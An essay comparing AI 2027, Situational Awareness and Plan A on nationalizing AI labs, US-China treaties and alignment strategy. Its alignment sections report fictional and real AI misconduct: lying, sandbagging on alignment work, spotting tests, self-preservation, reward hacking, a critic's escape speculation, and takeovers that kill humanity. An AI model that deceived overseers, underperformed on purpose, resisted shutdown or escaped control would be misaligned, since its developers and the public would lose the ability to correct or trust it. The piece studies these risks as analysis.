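In AI 2027, the US President considers nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027 but decides against it after his advisers, who are tech industry leaders, warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract instead.

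In AI 2027, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team after the theft of Agent-2. In May, the company's government contract requires security clearances within two months, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and AI safety sympathizers. By August, the government is wiretapping employees, which exposes the last spy. In October, a leaked memo warns that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Officials then amend the contract again to create an Oversight Committee, through which they and OpenBrain's executives jointly manage the company. The officials consider replacing the chief executive but back off when employees protest.

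As a stronger measure, the White House could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. Under the Act, the government could take the data centers of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

This gradual route seems more plausible than a sudden Project because most of the steps need only a change to an existing contract, whereas Aschenbrenner's version needs Congress to spend trillions. He also thought the discovery of Chinese infiltration was fairly likely to help trigger The Project, but in AI 2027 the government responds to China's theft of a leading model's weights by adding security personnel.

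### How the race ends in AI 2027

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, splits into two endings when the Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. DeepCent soon falls three months behind, and China's leader, afraid of both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. The two countries make a deal in 2029, after an enormous arms buildup, but their AI systems design it to serve the systems' own interests.

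In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the vote goes the other way and OpenBrain uses its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wants a lead for this purpose, but OpenBrain's is too small, and DeepCent has caught up by December 2027. Meanwhile, the President has used the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. Their leaders accept this "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project. So the American companies do merge, and the merger falls within Aschenbrenner's dates and is about as voluntary as he expected.

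OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's computing power, and China wants a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Their engineers think they could verify an agreement, for instance with tamper-resistant devices that report what each chip is doing, but neither government believes this would stop the other from cheating, and they reach no agreement. In February 2028 the President decides to race for outright victory.

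The United States and China reach a treaty in July 2028, after the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government for a share of the resources in space. Publicly, both countries agree to replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. In 2030, the AI systems on both sides help stage a bloodless coup in China, and elections follow.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either ending of AI 2027. In both, the US and Chinese governments sign a deal only after superintelligent systems have worked out the terms, which makes it hard for people to check what they are agreeing to.

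### Plan A's treaty

In *Plan A* the governments negotiate in 2029, eleven years before superintelligence arrives. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China declare all their AI computing power, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models, though companies can keep running existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". Companies must publish their algorithms and let others examine their models, but they keep the weights of the most advanced models private, because a secret project could use them to start an intelligence explosion.

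Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present Kokotajlo's argument that inspectors could enforce this. About 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare, and monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up, so each would be tempted to break the agreement before the other did. *Plan A* answers that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects.

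As a further, stranger safeguard, the plan has China build its new data centers in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other have them. This is supposed to stop either side from restarting the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building these data centers is a good idea only if both the verification and the destruction are reliable, which would be hard for two governments to ensure in a crisis.

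China has a fairly clear reason to sign, since in the story it is behind and the gap is growing. The United States would have to give up an advantage, and the authors expect its leading AI companies to oppose the plan. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it is only half a deal, because it details how to make computing power visible but includes no procedure for making decisions. The authors give something like *Plan A* a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which largely depends on it.

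A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post complained that *Plan A* leaves out a government takeover. The reader also thinks private ownership is incompatible with the treaty, because leaders who thought superintelligence dangerous enough to need a deal with China would be unlikely to leave it to private companies.

### Two objections

Governments usually buy militarily useful technology without taking over the companies that make it. Aschenbrenner's own comparison with Boeing suggests this, because the Pentagon has bought Boeing's aircraft since the Second World War and the company still sells airliners to private customers. On this view, most of AI 2027 shows the normal case, in which the American government is a demanding customer with strict security rules.

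Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons than aircraft, and that a chief executive who controlled it might overthrow the government. This is a good reason for the state to want a say in who commands superintelligence, but a weaker one for merging every company into one project, because the fictional Oversight Committee in AI 2027 gets much the same say through a contract.

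Another objection is that talk of a race helps to cause one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies securitization theory, which holds that political actors make something a security issue partly by describing it as one. The essay argues that Aschenbrenner puts national security so far ahead of other concerns that he repeats the most dangerous kind of story great powers have told about threats to humanity. It also criticizes him for not properly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. Hanania's *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* treats better security at AI companies as an easy improvement, separate from Aschenbrenner's broader argument about the race.

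Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to notice trillion-dollar data centers and the automation of software engineering whatever anyone writes about them. That is probably right, but it only explains why China would enter the race. American officials still have to decide whether to offer a treaty, and they are less likely to offer one if they have read that it can't work. Vice President Vance, for one, has read AI 2027, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

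### Events up to December 2026

Mahmood's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee in April 2026 put China's most advanced AI about seven months behind America's, close to the six-month gap in AI 2027. The American side looks less like AI 2027, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new scenario by the AI Futures Project, has two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. With three companies so close together, a President would find it harder to choose one to receive everyone else's chips.

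Mahmood also told the committee that Chinese companies had sometimes competed legitimately, but that their successes should increasingly be seen in light of a state-backed campaign to steal American AI technology. In *2028 AI Leadership*, Anthropic complains of Chinese "distillation attacks", where distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

Moving researchers to a secure site would not stop distillation while the company still sold access to its models, because distillation doesn't require breaking into a server. Anthropic asks policymakers to disrupt distillation and tighten export controls. It argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage in computing power. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view of the race, though Anthropic comes to it through export policy.

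The Pentagon has been in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute fits both sides of the argument about nationalization. As Aschenbrenner predicted, the government wants the final say over how it uses the technology, but so far it has sought this as a customer rather than as an owner. His forecast extends to 2028, so it could still come true.

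In *AI 2027*, China approaches American diplomats in August 2027 without success. In reality, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 China's top diplomat said Beijing was "accelerating the establishment of a global AI cooperation organization", according to Semafor. *Plan A* would require each country to declare its data centers and let the other check them.

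## Alignment and how the scenarios end

The American lead that Aschenbrenner wants and the treaty in *Plan A* would both give researchers more time to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives.

### Aschenbrenner's plan

In his essay *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner describes alignment as an unsolved but solvable technical problem. He writes that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI. He worries more about general chaos, including new weapons of mass destruction and destructive wars.

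When Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* in 2024, developers steered their models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate what a model does and training strengthens the behavior they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell good behavior from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman model that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. No rater could tell whether the code contained a security backdoor, so RLHF could not discourage backdoors. He saw early signs of the problem in the pay of people who rate and label model outputs, which had risen from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for the hardest questions.

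Aschenbrenner also gives the example of a company that trains a model by trial and error to run a business and make money. Lying and fraud sometimes make money, so the model may well learn to do both. The company would like to add rules such as "don't lie" and "don't break the law", but with RLHF it can enforce them only when it notices a violation. Aschenbrenner treats the choice of values as a separate question. People don't yet know how to make a system much smarter than themselves reliably follow whatever rules they choose.

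His plan, which he calls muddling through, has two stages. In the first, people align models that are somewhat better than humans, good enough to start automating AI research but still built much like today's. He compares this to a smart high schooler supervising someone with a PhD. With true superintelligence, the supervisor would be a first grader. He would combine several methods:

- Expert evaluation relies on the fact that judging work is easier than producing it. A paper can take months to write and a couple of hours to assess. This only goes so far, since GPT-3 could not reliably catch GPT-4 misbehaving.
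- Scalable oversight uses AI assistants to help people check other AI systems, for instance by pointing out one suspicious line in a million. Aschenbrenner expects it to help with large volumes of work, but less with ideas that the human supervisor can't understand.
- Research on generalization asks whether a model trained to be honest on problems people can check stays honest on problems they can't. Aschenbrenner and his OpenAI colleagues studied this by having a small model supervise a larger one, which closed some of the gap between them.
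- Interpretability means examining what happens inside a model. He doubts that anyone can fully reverse-engineer a superhuman system, but thinks a working "AI lie detector" is achievable. Researchers can also read the chain of thought, provided that it stays legible and reflects the model's actual reasoning.
- In adversarial testing, researchers deliberately give a model a hidden bad behavior and see whether safety training removes it. In early experiments, some of these "sleeper agents" survived the training.

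In the second stage, millions of copies of the aligned models work out how to align the next generation. Aschenbrenner sees no way for people to align a vast superintelligence directly. He wants companies to commit a large fraction of their computing power to this work if necessary, and to be very confident in alignment before each further order of magnitude. In case alignment fails, he also wants defenses such as data centers cut off from the internet and models that know little biology or chemistry.

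Aschenbrenner thinks there is a "pretty reasonable shot" that the first stage, aligning somewhat superhuman systems, will mostly work. He fears that an intelligence explosion may leave less than a year for the second, aligning superintelligence. Within that year, human feedback would stop working and failures would go from embarrassing to catastrophic. The models would probably also stop reasoning in English, because it is inefficient. He imagines a company that catches its model misbehaving in a test, adjusts the training until the problem disappears, and presses on because China has just stolen the weights.

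### The same plan in AI 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain follows a plan similar to Aschenbrenner's, which Kokotajlo and colleagues credit to Leike and Sutskever (2023). Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led, which helps explain the resemblance. OpenBrain trains each model to follow the "Spec", a document that sets out its goals and rules. It tests and monitors the model and, once satisfied, uses it to develop better ways of aligning the next one.

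Agent-2 is mostly aligned. It flatters people somewhat and repeats the company line, but it does try to do what they ask.

Agent-3 is harder to judge, partly because it no longer reasons only in words. Existing models write their thoughts out as tokens, which are fragments of text that each carry about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 can instead feed long lists of numbers back into itself, which could carry over 1,000 times as much. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". It makes the model more capable, but researchers can't read it, so they have to ask the model to summarize its thoughts.

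In AI 2027, Agent-3 tells white lies, covers up failures and, before its honesty training, sometimes invents data. The training makes these incidents rarer, but the researchers can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where they can check its answers, but on other subjects it still tells people what they want to hear. It tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good, though it isn't plotting against the company. Its test results are consistent with both an aligned model and a misaligned one that is waiting for a chance to act, but OpenBrain uses it to align Agent-4 anyway.

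Alignment research is at a disadvantage in AI 2027. An experiment that makes a model smarter usually produces a number that researchers can check, so Agent-3 reports it honestly. It is much harder to measure whether an experiment has made a model trustworthy, so Agent-3 is more likely to give the alignment team a flattering answer.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 works against its makers. It does most of its assigned tasks, since the company would notice if it stopped, but it deliberately underperforms on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. It intends to align its successor, Agent-5, to itself instead of to the company's Spec.

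### How training produces Agent-4

In AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-4's bad goals arise from training, without anyone at OpenBrain intending them. Alignment training first succeeds in making Agent-3 a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. OpenBrain then trains the model to complete difficult tasks, which gradually distorts this character. The model may come to interpret "honest" too loosely for it to limit what the model does, or decide that being helpful justifies lying. It also learns to gather information, resources and influence because they help with almost any task, and eventually it pursues them for their own sake.

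Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more of this training. Copies of Agent-3 help supervise it, but they can't understand its neuralese, and Agent-4 can make itself look good to them. It ends up treating the Spec the way a chief executive might treat regulations, complying only when necessary. Individual copies are shut down all the time and don't mind, but the collective tries to preserve itself, for much the same reasons that human organizations do.

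AI 2027 presents this as a guess and says there is no consensus about what goals early AGIs would have, but it does cite some evidence. OpenAI researchers found that a model in training had hacked its grading system to get higher scores, and they caught it partly because it had written "let's hack" in its chain of thought. So training on tasks can reward cheating, but readable reasoning can also reveal it. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AI systems to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be better.

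### The endings

By the time the Oversight Committee votes, there is a good deal of evidence against Agent-4. Adding random noise to its copies improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if they had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes for deceptive thoughts keep going off, although they also produce false alarms. Both endings start from this evidence.

In the race ending, OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 solely to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains power mostly by giving excellent advice and lobbying well. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. Hardly anyone notices, because medicine improves, poverty ends, and most people think alignment has been solved. In 2030, the AI that Agent-5 and its Chinese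 counterpart designed together decides that people are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. It keeps brain scans of the dead and creates humanlike creatures to admire its work.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question the copies separately. The copies can't agree on a story, so they contradict one another, and the researchers find enough lies to justify shutting Agent-4 down.

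OpenBrain goes back to older models and builds Safer-1, which thinks in English, and avoids training it to make its thoughts look nice. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and see any plot. The researchers try many training methods, compare the resulting reasoning with the Spec, and use what they learn to train Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-2 can understand Safer-3, though people can't, and Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4.

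Even this ending depends on AI systems aligning their successors, as Aschenbrenner proposed. The main change is starting with a model whose reasoning people can read. By Safer-4, the researchers are again relying on a safety case written mostly by AI, and if it is wrong, they won't find out until it is too late.

In the slowdown ending, humanity survives, grows rich and begins to settle the solar system, but most people have little influence. Many live on a basic income or do makeshift government jobs. The Oversight Committee, which now has 10 to 20 members, commands the AI systems. AI 2027 leaves open whether its members share that power with Congress and the public or keep it indefinitely. Successful alignment makes the AI obedient but does not settle whom it should obey. In a related point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies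 of one to three of their smartest models, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

In Clymer's story, the AI system U3 also starts out with an ethical character and loses it after its developers let it reason without words. It then sabotages the research that might have exposed it. Other companies' AI systems warn that U3 is misaligned, but officials assume that competitors just want to slow the leader down. U3 provokes a war between the United States and China and then releases a pandemic, and by January 2027 only 3 percent of people are alive. It has kept "a grain of morality", so it houses the survivors comfortably under glass domes, where they have no say over anything outside. On The Cognitive Revolution, Clymer put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 40 percent, but did not limit that estimate to the story's two-year timetable.

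Aschenbrenner doesn't describe a particular ending. He writes that if alignment remains unsolved, superintelligent systems might "simply conspire to cut out the humans", suddenly or gradually.

### Whether to trust a model with its successor

Situational Awareness and AI 2027 both expect companies to face ambiguous evidence under great pressure. They disagree mainly about whether a model that passes its tests is likely to be safe enough to align its successor.

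The less likely a scheming model is to pass a test for scheming, the more reassuring a pass is. Suppose researchers think there is a 30 percent chance that a model is scheming, and that an honest model would pass 99 percent of the time. A pass reduces the chance of scheming to about 4 percent if a scheming model would pass 10 percent of the time, but only to about 29 percent if it would pass 95 percent of the time. Aschenbrenner is fairly hopeful that researchers can catch the first generation of scheming models by using lie detectors and reading the models' reasoning. In AI 2027, the tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's ordinary work, so Agent-4 can tell when it is being tested and behaves well.

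The same reasoning applies to the good behavior of current models. Patel wrote that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well future AI would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's systems "seem to be pretty nice". The good behavior of these systems is encouraging for Aschenbrenner's first stage, which relies on a model only somewhat more capable than people behaving well. It is weaker evidence against AI 2027, where Agent-2 is mostly aligned and Agent-3 appears to be. Kokotajlo told Patel that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, but he corrected Patel's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead by then.

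In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that a model could fail to align its successor even if it isn't scheming. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. AIs doing this research could make mistakes on these tasks that nobody detects, then combine the results into a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment.

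Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be a worse problem in automated research than in human research. Training tends to remove the errors that reviewers catch and leave those they miss. The remaining errors may look unlike human ones, or depend on arguments that people can't evaluate. Automated researchers that share weights and training data may also share blind spots. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but three copies of the same model might all miss it one time in ten.

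This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's second stage, because a million more researchers add little if they all make the same mistake. It also makes Agent-3's failure more believable than Agent-4's treachery, because Agent-3's failure requires no hidden goals. Bowkis and colleagues say only that such a failure could happen. They conclude that developers must train AI to do fuzzy tasks reliably, and they consider generalization and scalable oversight, both on Aschenbrenner's list, the leading candidate methods. Both would face new difficulties when used to supervise alignment research.

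Other critics think AI 2027 is too hopeful. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's opinion and not the institute's, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The critic objects that OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down too easily, arguing that a system that capable would have read AI 2027 and escaped from its data center as a precaution. In the scenario, Agent-4 stays put because it expects OpenBrain to keep giving it more responsibility. That makes sense while nobody suspects it, but less once the safety team starts asking for a shutdown. The AI Futures Project has since departed from this part of the story in its scenario about competing superhuman AIs, which a reader praised for exploring how Agent-4 might resist.

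The MIRI piece also questions how the researchers arrive at Safer-2. They don't train Safer-1 directly to have harmless-looking thoughts, but they try many training methods and keep what seems to work. Some methods might produce an aligned model, and others a model that has learned to hide its intentions even in its chain of thought. Both would look good, so the researchers could end up keeping either. The AI 2027 team accepts part of this criticism, saying that the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions".

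The critic thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. The critic recalls Kokotajlo saying on another podcast that he is much less pessimistic about superintelligence if it arrives after 2030, and agrees with him. The critic also argues that researchers can already do useful alignment work on existing models, so companies no longer need to race ahead to find out what the problem looks like.
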